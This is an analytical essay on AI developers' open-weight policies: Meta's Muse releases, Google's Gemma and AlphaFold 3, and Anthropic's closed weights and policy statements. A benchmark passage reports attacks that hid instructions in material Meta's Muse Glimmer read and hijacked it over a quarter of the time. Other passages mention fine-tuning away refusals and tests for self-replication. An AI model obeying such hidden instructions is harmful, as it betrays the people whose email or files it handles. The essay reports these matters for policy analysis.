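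He also writes that defenders must always have more power than attackers, with more computing capacity and sometimes better models, so his answer to misuse depends on that advantage. This view fits well with publishing good models while keeping the best ones closed, which is roughly what Meta went on to do.

Zuckerberg is less sure about biology, where he sees few precedents to learn from and a need for humility. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered, perhaps because it pays less than hacking. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. In the meantime, he wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants faster approval of new treatments.

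Controlling materials is a better defence than the one he offered in 2024, which relied mainly on larger actors having more computing power. It works whatever model an attacker uses, including a Chinese one. But the historical record is weak evidence, because attacks may have been rare partly due to their difficulty, which a capable model could reduce. Waiting for harmful cases is also a poor plan for open weights, because Meta couldn't recall them after the first attack.

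### Distillation

Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that all models learn from human knowledge and that open developers routinely learn from each other's models. He complained that American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs don't, and wanted the US government to ease these restrictions so that American open models could lead.

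The principle is attractive, and Meta is poorly placed to reject it because it trained its models on other people's books. But Meta hasn't always followed it, since its early Llama licences limited the use of outputs. The principle would also benefit Meta in 2026, because Meta trails OpenAI and Anthropic and has more to learn from their outputs than they have from Meta's. Companies would have less reason to pay for original research if anyone could cheaply copy the results. Zuckerberg didn't explain how he would deal with that.

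He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, but that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". In 2024, he had used the speed of competition to argue that a developer loses little by publishing a model, but in 2026 that same speed made a short delay in publishing very valuable.

### What had changed since the letter

In both the essay and the letter, Zuckerberg argued for personal superintelligence for everyone and against centralised AI, but he did not promise in either one to publish everything. In August he committed to "resume releasing some open source models soon", and "some" leaves Meta about as free to choose as "careful" did in the essay. The main change was in how he described the risk. In 2025, he expected more powerful models to give Meta new reasons to hold weights back. A year later, when models were more powerful,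 he wrote that restricting what people can use leads towards centralisation and a loss of checks and balances.

His only stated reason for the timing was that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running". This organisational reason fits the record, since after Llama 4 the company had little worth publishing until the new lab produced something. But it doesn't explain why Meta cited safety when it withheld Muse Spark in April, or what had made that concern manageable by August.

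Reporters and analysts offered other reasons. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic and to reassure investors. She also noted that Chinese open models were getting close to the best American ones, which gave Meta a political argument for support from Washington. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to customers, who were paying more to run AI and wanted control over their models. Both accounts are plausible. Meta had joined other companies in a public letter supporting open weights only weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, so he was also arguing in an ongoing political dispute.

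### The board's new role

Zuckerberg wrote that it wasn't in anyone's interest for him to decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence. Meta would therefore give its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar.

Requiring the board to approve the criteria is more than Meta had offered before, because directors can at least ask awkward questions before the weights are public. In 2024 the only safeguard was Zuckerberg's own judgement, and the 2025 framework left the company to apply its own rules. The board's independence has limits, since Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can therefore choose its directors. He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is founder-controlled, but didn't say what would happen if he and the directors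 disagreed.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta released its first open Muse model on the day of the essay, sixteen months after Llama 4. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits, with little or no loss on the tasks the model was built for, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). A small helper model can speed up text generation by drafting several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

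Meta distilled Glimmer from its closed Muse models and designed it to act as an agent, using software tools and working through a task in many steps. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares it on two dozen tests with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Glimmer came first on about half of the tests.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) |
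|---|---|---|---|
| Using many software tools (MCP Atlas) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Pro) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| Attacks that hijacked the model (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |

The last row matters for an agent with access to someone's email or files. In that test, attackers hid instructions in material the model read, and took control of the model more than a quarter of the time.

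Glimmer was a useful model, and Meta gave up little by releasing it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, because it was far smaller than anything Meta needed to sell and rivals already offered close substitutes. Zuckerberg's other promise that day was a better test of his essay. He said Meta would publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks".

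### The Muse Spark weights

Meta kept that promise just over nine weeks later, on 15 October 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, confirms that the model builds on the August release. It can process a million tokens at once, enough for a large software project, and accepts images and audio as well as text.

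The engineers said the extra safety training was meant to make the model harder to misuse "without system guardrails". That responds to the weakness in April's safety case, which had relied partly on protections around the model. Meta also said the model met the release thresholds in the latest version of its safety policy, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

Meta's announcement doesn't mention the board or any test of how dangerous the model becomes after an attacker retrains it, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. On the same day, Meta added support for Muse Spark Open to its public fine-tuning software, which helps a company that wants a better coding assistant and equally helps someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later. It would have been better to publish the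 report first, because nobody can reverse the release.

By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. The company had launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and had since unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger, closed model. Meta's rivals still learned something fairly recent from the release, because Muse Spark Open shares its base model with 1.3 and differs in its later training. But Meta had kept 1.2 to itself for about two months, roughly as long as the advantage that Zuckerberg had called incredibly valuable.

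When Meta launched 1.3, it wouldn't say whether it would release that model's weights too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models that doesn't cover frontier models, so Meta had little to gain in the EU from releasing the weights.

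## Why does Google release Gemma but keep Gemini closed?

Google used to release the weights of its best language models. BERT, released in 2018, and T5, released in 2019 with up to 11 billion parameters, were among the strongest models of their time. But Google withheld the weights of LaMDA, a conversational model it announced in 2021, and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it announced in April 2022. Google worried that LaMDA would say false or offensive things, which is a good reason to keep a chatbot off the public internet but a weaker reason to keep its weights from researchers.

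Google kept publishing papers, though, and after ChatGPT came out, that began to look like helping competitors. OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that February that papers would have to wait until the work had gone into products. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that some of Google's papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

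### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The Google employee who wrote it argued that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open models caught up with both.

The evidence came from the two months after LLaMA leaked from Meta. Hobbyists had got the model running on laptops and phones. They had also taught it to follow instructions for about $100, using a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anyone could build on anyone else's improvements, so progress was quick. The author thought Google's giant models were slowing the company down because every experiment on them cost so much.

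The author concluded from this that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. The author also argued that the leak had helped Meta more than anyone, because outsiders were now improving Meta's design for free, and that Google should therefore publish its smaller models and try to put itself at the centre of this work, as it had with Android and Chrome.

The memo was one employee's view and never company policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said in July of that year that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, according to Roth's *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*. The memo's argument was also flawed, because every $100 improvement started from weights that Meta had spent millions of dollars to train. Companies with large budgets also made the open models that now come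 closest to the best closed ones. Nine months after the leak, Google did publish small models, much as the memo's author had suggested. There is no sign that the memo caused this, and by then Llama 2 had given Google a more obvious reason.

### Open, but not "open source"

Google launched Gemma on 21 February 2024, in sizes of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. It drew on the research behind Gemini, Google's closed family of models, but was much weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the larger Gemma scored 64%, against 84% for Gemini Ultra, then Google's strongest model.

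Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) argued that releasing Gemma would help research and give more developers access to AI. Google also had a safety reason for releasing Gemma. Most safety tools were designed for models whose developers controlled access and could filter requests, and Google thought the industry needed open models to work on before it could build tools suited to open models.

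Google also said at the time that developers use open models and APIs at different stages of their work. A team might try an idea on Gemini through the API, without needing its own hardware, and then fine-tune Gemma for a narrow task it has to run millions of times. Greg Brockman expressed the same idea when he described gpt-oss as complementary to OpenAI's paid products. This approach works best when the open model is clearly weaker than the one for sale. Google can also earn money from people who never pay for Gemini by renting them machines to run Gemma, as *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) advertised.

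While Mark Zuckerberg was calling Llama open source, Google called Gemma "open" and explained why it avoided the term "open source". Google wanted developers to agree to avoid harmful uses. An open-source licence can't require that, so Google wrote its own terms.

Those terms allowed commercial use and had no equivalent of Meta's 700-million-user clause. But they covered any model trained on Gemma's outputs to imitate it. They also let Google restrict uses it believed broke the rules, though Google had no technical means of doing so on other people's computers.

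### Four generations

| Release | Largest model | Gemini generation at the time | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, February 2024 | 7 billion parameters | 1.0 and 1.5 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 2, June 2024 | 27 billion | 1.5 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 27 billion | 2.0 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion | 3 | Apache 2.0 |

The largest Gemma has hardly grown since mid-2024, because Google wants it to fit on a single data-centre graphics card. Most of its improvement since then has come from better training, including distillation from larger models. In its technical report on Gemma 3, Google rated the 27-billion-parameter version as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it had announced 13 months earlier. Two weeks after Gemma 3 came out, Google launched the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

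Gemma 4 shares research with Gemini 3, whose Pro version came out in late 2025, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, reported that the 31-billion-parameter version ranked third among the world's open models on Arena AI, a ranking based on users' votes. The post did not compare Gemma with Gemini. A 26-billion-parameter version uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, and two smaller models run offline on phones. In June, Google added a size for laptops, announced in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026).

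Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026) celebrated the billionth download that August. Google was still building on Gemma 4 in December, when it released CellGemma, an open model that predicts how cells react to drugs (Razzaq, 2026).

### Testing a model that can't be recalled

In 2024, Google said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when judging the risk of abuse, because it would have fewer ways to limit misuse after release. It tested whether Gemma could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hack, or copy itself to other machines and keep running (autonomous replication).

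Google didn't say what threshold it had set, and its post doesn't mention testing how harmful Gemma could become if retrained, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Google gave more detail about Gemma 2. In the technical report, the largest version solved 34 of 76 beginners' hacking puzzles, one of 13 harder ones and none of another 13 that were more realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 of the 76.

When Google released Gemma 3, it said it often judges weaker models by its tests of stronger ones. But because Gemma had become better at science, Google separately tested whether the model could help someone make harmful substances, and found that the risk was low.

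Judging Gemma's safety by Gemini's is reasonable as long as Gemini is safe, because if the larger model can't help anyone build a weapon, a smaller one from the same research probably can't either. That inference no longer holds once the larger model gets close to the danger level, and in August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with such weapons. In the Gemma 4 launch post, Google promised the same infrastructure security as for its closed models, which is different from a stricter standard for misuse.

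Google can only partly withdraw Gemma after releasing it. In late 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented allegations of misconduct against her, and Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that other people had been asking it factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and every downloaded copy kept working. By April 2026, Gemma was available on AI Studio again, in its fourth version.

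### Why Gemma 4 has a different licence

*Gemma 4* (2026), an announcement on Google's open-source blog, confirms that Gemma 4 is the first generation released under Apache 2.0. Google gave three reasons for the choice: autonomy, because developers can modify the models however they like; control, because they can run them privately on their own machines; and clarity, because lawyers already understand a standard licence. In the launch post, Google said only that it had listened to developers' feedback.

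Of the reasons Google gives for moving Gemma to the Apache 2.0 license, only clarity explains the change. Developers could already modify earlier versions of Gemma and run them on their own machines, but they lacked certainty about license conditions that Google had written itself. By 2026 they had little reason to accept those conditions, because OpenAI's gpt-oss and many of Alibaba's Qwen models already carried Apache 2.0. Google doesn't mention these rivals among its reasons, but they probably influenced the decision heavily.

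In 2024 Google presented its ban on harmful uses as part of developing AI responsibly, but it later dropped the ban for a much more capable model. This probably reduced safety only slightly, since a person planning a crime won't be deterred by a breach of contract, but the same reasoning implies that the ban was never much of a safeguard.

### What Hassabis says about the strongest models

In August 2024, on Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said that openness is almost always good but made an exception for technology with dangerous uses, including advanced AI. He thought open models were fine for the moment but expected them to become dangerous in two to four years, or once models got better at acting on their own. He compared open release to a one-way door, meaning that it can't be reversed. As a compromise, he tentatively suggested that labs publish only models about a year behind the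 frontier, which was roughly what Google was doing with Gemma.

A year's delay lets a developer find out what a model can do before everyone has it. But a dangerous frontier model today will be old enough to release next year, unless somebody also checks how dangerous it is in absolute terms, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study recommended.

Hassabis's own forecasts make this a practical worry. In an April interview with the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said Google assumes that a frontier model's abilities will fit into a tiny model six months to a year later. In July he told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He stressed that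 future closed models would be dangerous too. If both forecasts are right, a future Gemma could be one of the models he is worried about.

In the April interview, he also gave reasons unrelated to misuse. He said nobody has enough spare computing power to make two frontier models at maximum size. Google had decided "for now" to open the models it wants to run on phones, glasses and robots, because they are "vulnerable anyway" once on people's devices. He also wanted Western open models to be available, since the Chinese ones were in the lead.

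The point about devices holds for the smallest models, because weights stored on millions of phones won't stay secret for long. But it doesn't apply to the 31-billion-parameter version, which is far too large for a phone. The argument about computing power is stranger, because Google could publish Gemini's weights without training anything new. A shortage of computing power matters only if Google has already decided to keep its best model closed and is considering whether to build another one to give away.

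In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed safety testing before release for all models above certain capability thresholds, open or closed, and an exemption for models below them. Gemma would presumably be exempt as long as it stays below the thresholds. Later that month, around the time Google signed the industry's letter on open weights, Hassabis endorsed "a strong and secure open ecosystem", according to Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026). He may have less say in future releases after Google reorganised its AI division in August, a change he said would let him focus on long-term strategy and science, according to AFP's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026).

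### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind faced a similar choice with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and biologists around the world adopted it. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it worth much more to a drug company. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a short list of permitted molecules.

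More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly check the results or build on them, and that Nature normally expects authors to share their code.

Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts about biosecurity and other matters before publication. But Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, also openly gave a commercial reason. The lab wanted scientists to benefit without compromising the drug business of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Hassabis also runs. Within days of publication, the lab promised to give academics the model within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could apply for the weights. Other groups had started to publish similar models by then.

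The terms fit the commercial reason better than the safety one. They exclude every drug company, even those with excellent security, but allow access to academics who fill in a form. A lab concerned only with misuse would have had no reason to exclude commercial work, though screening applicants does offer some protection. Hassabis said in his 2026 interview that Google had released AlphaFold for free, which is true of AlphaFold 2 but only partly true of AlphaFold 3.

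### Has Google's position changed?

Google's policy changed once, some time between T5 in 2019 and LaMDA in 2021, when it stopped releasing the weights of its strongest language models. That was before ChatGPT and well before Chinese open models became serious competition. Google was also already releasing weaker models while keeping its strongest closed before it launched Gemma. In October 2022, Google researchers described in a single paper how they had trained both T5 and PaLM to follow instructions better. Google released the improved T5 models but not the improved PaLM.

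With Gemma, Google turned its habit of releasing some models' weights into a product line, with regular releases and a public explanation. It has since loosened the licence and published much better small models, and competition is a likely reason for both. Gemini remains closed. Hassabis has given several reasons for this, and the risk of misuse is the most persuasive because it is the only one that would still apply if Google had nothing to sell. But misuse does not easily explain why Google has never published the weights of PaLM, which was far weaker than the Gemma models it now gives away.

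## Why has Anthropic kept its model weights closed?

Anthropic has sold access to its Claude models since 2023 and has never published the weights of one. Masnick noted in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (July 2026) that the company had released no open-weight model of any kind, and there is no sign that it has released one since. Google also keeps its best models closed, but it releases the weights of smaller ones.

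Although Anthropic keeps its model weights closed, it publishes data, safety research and software. In 2022 it released about 170,000 comparisons in which people had picked the better of two chatbot answers, along with nearly 39,000 attempts to make a model misbehave. Dario Amodei regards the company's safety research as a public good, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. The software requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders first used it on small open models from Google and Meta.

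The reluctance to publish weights predates Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 post about withholding GPT-2, before OpenAI sold any language models. He later said that decisions such as when to release a model were among the reasons he and his co-founders left to do things their own way.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei gave his first detailed public account of the risks on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected models to supply all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards. He warned that attackers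 could then build their own model, steal one, or adapt a powerful enough open model if one was available.

When Senator Blumenthal asked about open source near the end of the hearing, Amodei replied that openness speeds up most sciences and that small and medium-sized open models were fine, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He thought even the largest open models released by then carried limited risks. But he said the trend was heading down "a very dangerous path" because developers lose control of a model after releasing it. He allowed that someone might find guardrails that survive release, and wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open models to do so.

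His forecast was fairly accurate, at least by the developers' own assessments. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic began, as a precaution, to treat some of their models as possibly able to give novices serious help with biological weapons. Neither company had shown that a novice could build a working weapon with a chatbot's help.

### Guarding the weights

In his written testimony, Amodei asked the government to protect trained models in the same way as chips, because a model could leave the country through theft or publication ("cybertheft or uncontrolled release").

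Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As a model's dangerous abilities grow, Anthropic has to strengthen its controls on the model's use and its protection of the weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety standards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit was 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.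 Anthropic designed this level to stop criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim that the controls would stop a government's best hackers.

Anthropic spends heavily to keep criminals from copying its recent models, and publishing the weights would defeat the purpose. It also couldn't enforce its controls on use after publication. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason for keeping these models' weights closed, which it wrote down in advance and has paid to act on.

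The policy does much less to explain why the older models remain closed. Anthropic launched every Claude model before Opus 4 at a lower safety level, and anyone can now download stronger models from Meta or several Chinese companies. Publishing a Claude model from 2023 would hardly help an attacker who already has Muse Spark Open. Anthropic still has the older weights, because it has promised to preserve those of its publicly released models.

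Amodei hasn't said in his main statements on open weights why Anthropic keeps its own weights closed. Two likely reasons are that a release takes staff time and brings in no money, and that old weights would reveal design choices Anthropic may still be using. When an interviewer asked Amodei in 2025 why Claude was so good at programming, he said the company doesn't discuss that externally.

### "Red herring"

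In that interview, Amodei also made his best-known remark about open models, calling open source "a red herring". He was speaking to Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, released on 30 July 2025, the day Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The transcript in The Singju Post (2025) shows that Kantrowitz had asked a business question, whether customers could drop Claude if open models became good enough. News reports, however, placed the remark in a debate about openness in general.

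Amodei answered that openness works differently in AI. Programmers can read source code and add to each other's work, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A large model also needs expensive machines, so running it isn't free even if the download is. And cloud services increasingly let customers do what they would want the weights for, such as fine-tuning. He said that when DeepSeek's model appeared, he asked only whether it was better than Claude at the tasks that mattered.

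Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 interview that open weights lack some benefits of open source software, because people can't read weights as they read source code, which makes it harder to build on each other's work. He also pointed out that someone still has to pay to run an open model. He was right that weights are unreadable, but the hobbyists who got Meta's LLaMA running on laptops in 2023 built on each other's work anyway. Running a model does cost money, but competition between hosts limits what customers pay, so that cost gives Anthropic little protection from open-weight rivals.

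Anthropic is unusually exposed to that kind of competition. Amodei confirmed in the interview that most of its revenue came through the API. He also gave a hypothetical example in which a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, then earns $200 million from it in 2024 while spending $1 billion on the next one. The company loses $800 million in 2024, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. If the developer had published that model's weights, hosts that had paid nothing for the training could have undercut it in the year it was supposed to earn the money back. Unlike Meta and Google, Anthropic has no advertising revenue to cover such a loss.

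Amodei's "red herring" remark explains why he wasn't worried about other companies' open models, but his account of the economics better explains why he wouldn't want to publish Anthropic's.

### The statement of July 2026

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers five kinds of risk from AI, including systems with harmful goals of their own, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and governments that use it for total control. Most of the defences he proposes against misuse rely on the developer running the model and being able to turn people away. He also asks for strict export controls on chips. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

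Six months later, Amodei had to address open weights directly. A strong Chinese open model, Kimi K3, had led US officials to consider restrictions, and the other large developers had signed the industry letter opposing them. Anthropic published his reply on 27 July.

He begins by denying that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. This is consistent with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked for safety tests and accepted the open models of the time. But Anthropic wasn't neutral. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported five days earlier that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Officials who wanted a ban would have found those warnings useful.

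Amodei argues that barring American businesses from Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He concedes that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". This is a good argument, and it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, because some customers who lost access to Kimi would buy Claude instead.

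He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the computing power to run it. A year earlier, he had put more stress on the fact that such models aren't free. The two remarks are compatible. His description covers only models without dangerous capabilities, and he doesn't say which of today's models would qualify.

Amodei then ranks two threats. He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He thinks this threat doesn't depend on whether Chinese developers publish their weights, since the most dangerous model might be one they train in secret for the army.

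That is true of Chinese models but much less true of American ones. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the Chinese army could run the model too. This is one of the better reasons for keeping a frontier model closed, and it follows from Amodei's 2023 remark about uncontrolled release, although he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. Zuckerberg's answer is that China would steal the weights anyway, which is somewhat persuasive in Anthropic's case because the company doesn't claim to keep out the best state hackers.

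Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He says these risks may be greater with open models, because of the same loss of control he described to the Senate.

He supports three measures against these threats.

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Models improve fairly predictably with computing power, and China makes few advanced chips of its own, so he thinks it can't overtake American developers without American chips.
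- The government should deter large-scale distillation. Copying from a stronger model takes much less computing power than training from scratch, which partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but not past them.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

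He admits that the testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would join because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. He may be right, but he also wants to cut China off from chips, which gives its government a reason to refuse. Without China, the rule would bind Meta, but people could still download the latest Chinese models, such as Kimi.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

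Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claim that open weights strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". Like the signatories, he wants targeted legal and commercial rules for distillation. He disagrees with them about safety because he doubts that open weights will necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

In his biology example, an attacker might need only widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Zuckerberg's argument for giving everyone a strong model is more convincing for software.

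The biological argument depends on how hard the physical work still is. Even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for misuse was poor at troubleshooting experiments, so an attacker using it would still need laboratory skill. Governments can also restrict some of the materials. These obstacles make an attack less likely but wouldn't speed up the defence against one. Because an attack could cause a pandemic, Amodei can justify keeping the most capable models closed without showing that an attack is probable.

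He wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle such questions. Tests are worth running before an irreversible release because they can show whether a model would help an attacker. But they won't settle who benefits more, since they can't measure how much thousands of hospitals and researchers would gain from the same model.

### Has he been consistent?

Amodei writes that he has held these views for many years and that he and Anthropic have consistently advocated all three measures. His Senate testimony from almost exactly three years earlier is a fair way to check this account.

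| | July 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Secure the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment | No sales of powerful chips or equipment to China |
| Safety tests | Mandatory for new models | Mandatory for sufficiently capable models |
| Distillation | No mention | Deter large-scale operations |
| Main danger | Misuse, especially in biology | Authoritarian governments with the strongest AI |
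| Open models | Small ones fine, the trend very dangerous | A public good if harmless |

Amodei's positions on chips and testing both predate the dispute. He told ChinaTalk that he wrote his early 2025 essay on export controls because he thought people were drawing the wrong lessons from DeepSeek. The testing he now proposes is narrower than what he described to senators in 2023, when he suggested that a law could require all models to pass certain standards before deployment and said this might slow AI development substantially.

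Distillation is the exception, and "consistently" overstates how long he has cited it. In his 2023 written testimony, he worried about attackers stealing models but not about rivals learning from their outputs. That is understandable, since Chinese models were then far behind and few companies had much worth distilling.

His ranking of the threats has also changed. In 2023 he warned senators mainly about people misusing AI to cause mass harm, and he mentioned the balance of power between nations only briefly. By 2026 he ranked rival governments first. He now sounds less hostile to open models because he considers openness irrelevant to that threat, but his view of the most capable open models has hardly changed.

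### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's absence from the industry letter strengthened such accusations. The software developer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that Amodei's measures amount to a ban, even if he doesn't call them one.

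The chip controls would hold back Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, but they would help every American AI company, including Meta, which gives models away. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic more directly, because rivals want to copy its models in particular. People who favour open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also lead to restrictions on models whose developers never distilled anything. Masnick sees distillation as a way of learning from others' work. He thinks it is hypocritical of Anthropic to object, given that it trained on whatever text it could get and built a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit over those books for $1.5 billion, according to Axios.

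The testing rule is the hardest to judge. A closed model with dangerous knowledge can pass if filters on the developer's servers keep users away from that knowledge. An open model with the same knowledge would probably fail, because users can remove its safeguards. Even a fair test could therefore keep every open model near the frontier off the market while equally capable closed models went on sale. Amodei would say that this reflects a real difference in risk, which is a reasonable argument. Iaso's position is also reasonable, because the rule could have much the same effect as a ban for the most capable models.

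The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

Amodei answered the charge in a long post on X in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He added that open models only partly prevent the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing power.

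Sacks replied that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, and that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

The exemptions are a good answer for start-ups, which would face no new costs, but they don't help the open developers that threaten Anthropic's sales, such as Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Those companies' best models would almost certainly be capable enough to need testing. Anthropic also has far more to protect than it did in 2023, when it earned about $100 million. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026.

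Amodei was asking for mandatory tests when Anthropic had little revenue to defend, and he withheld GPT-2 before Anthropic existed. He has also opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have helped his company most directly. The simplest explanation is that he believes what he says about the risks, and that his beliefs happen to suit a company that sells access to closed models.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses Anthropic of a different inconsistency. She argues that when the US government forced the company to switch off Fable 5 in June, it defended itself with the same argument used in the industry letter to support open weights. But a company can object to a particular government order without accepting that nobody should be able to withdraw a model.

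### Taking the dangerous parts out first

In the July statement, Amodei mentions one line of research that might make open weights safer. Researchers at AE Studio, a software and AI research company, developed it with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method, called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules).

GRAM collects a model's dangerous knowledge in removable modules. Before training, the researchers add a few extra neurons to every layer and assign a group of them, called a module, to each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works as usual. When the training text is about virology, the model can use all its knowledge to predict the next word, but the training changes mostly the virology module and often leaves the general weights frozen. The virology knowledge builds up in that module, which the developer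 can delete afterwards.

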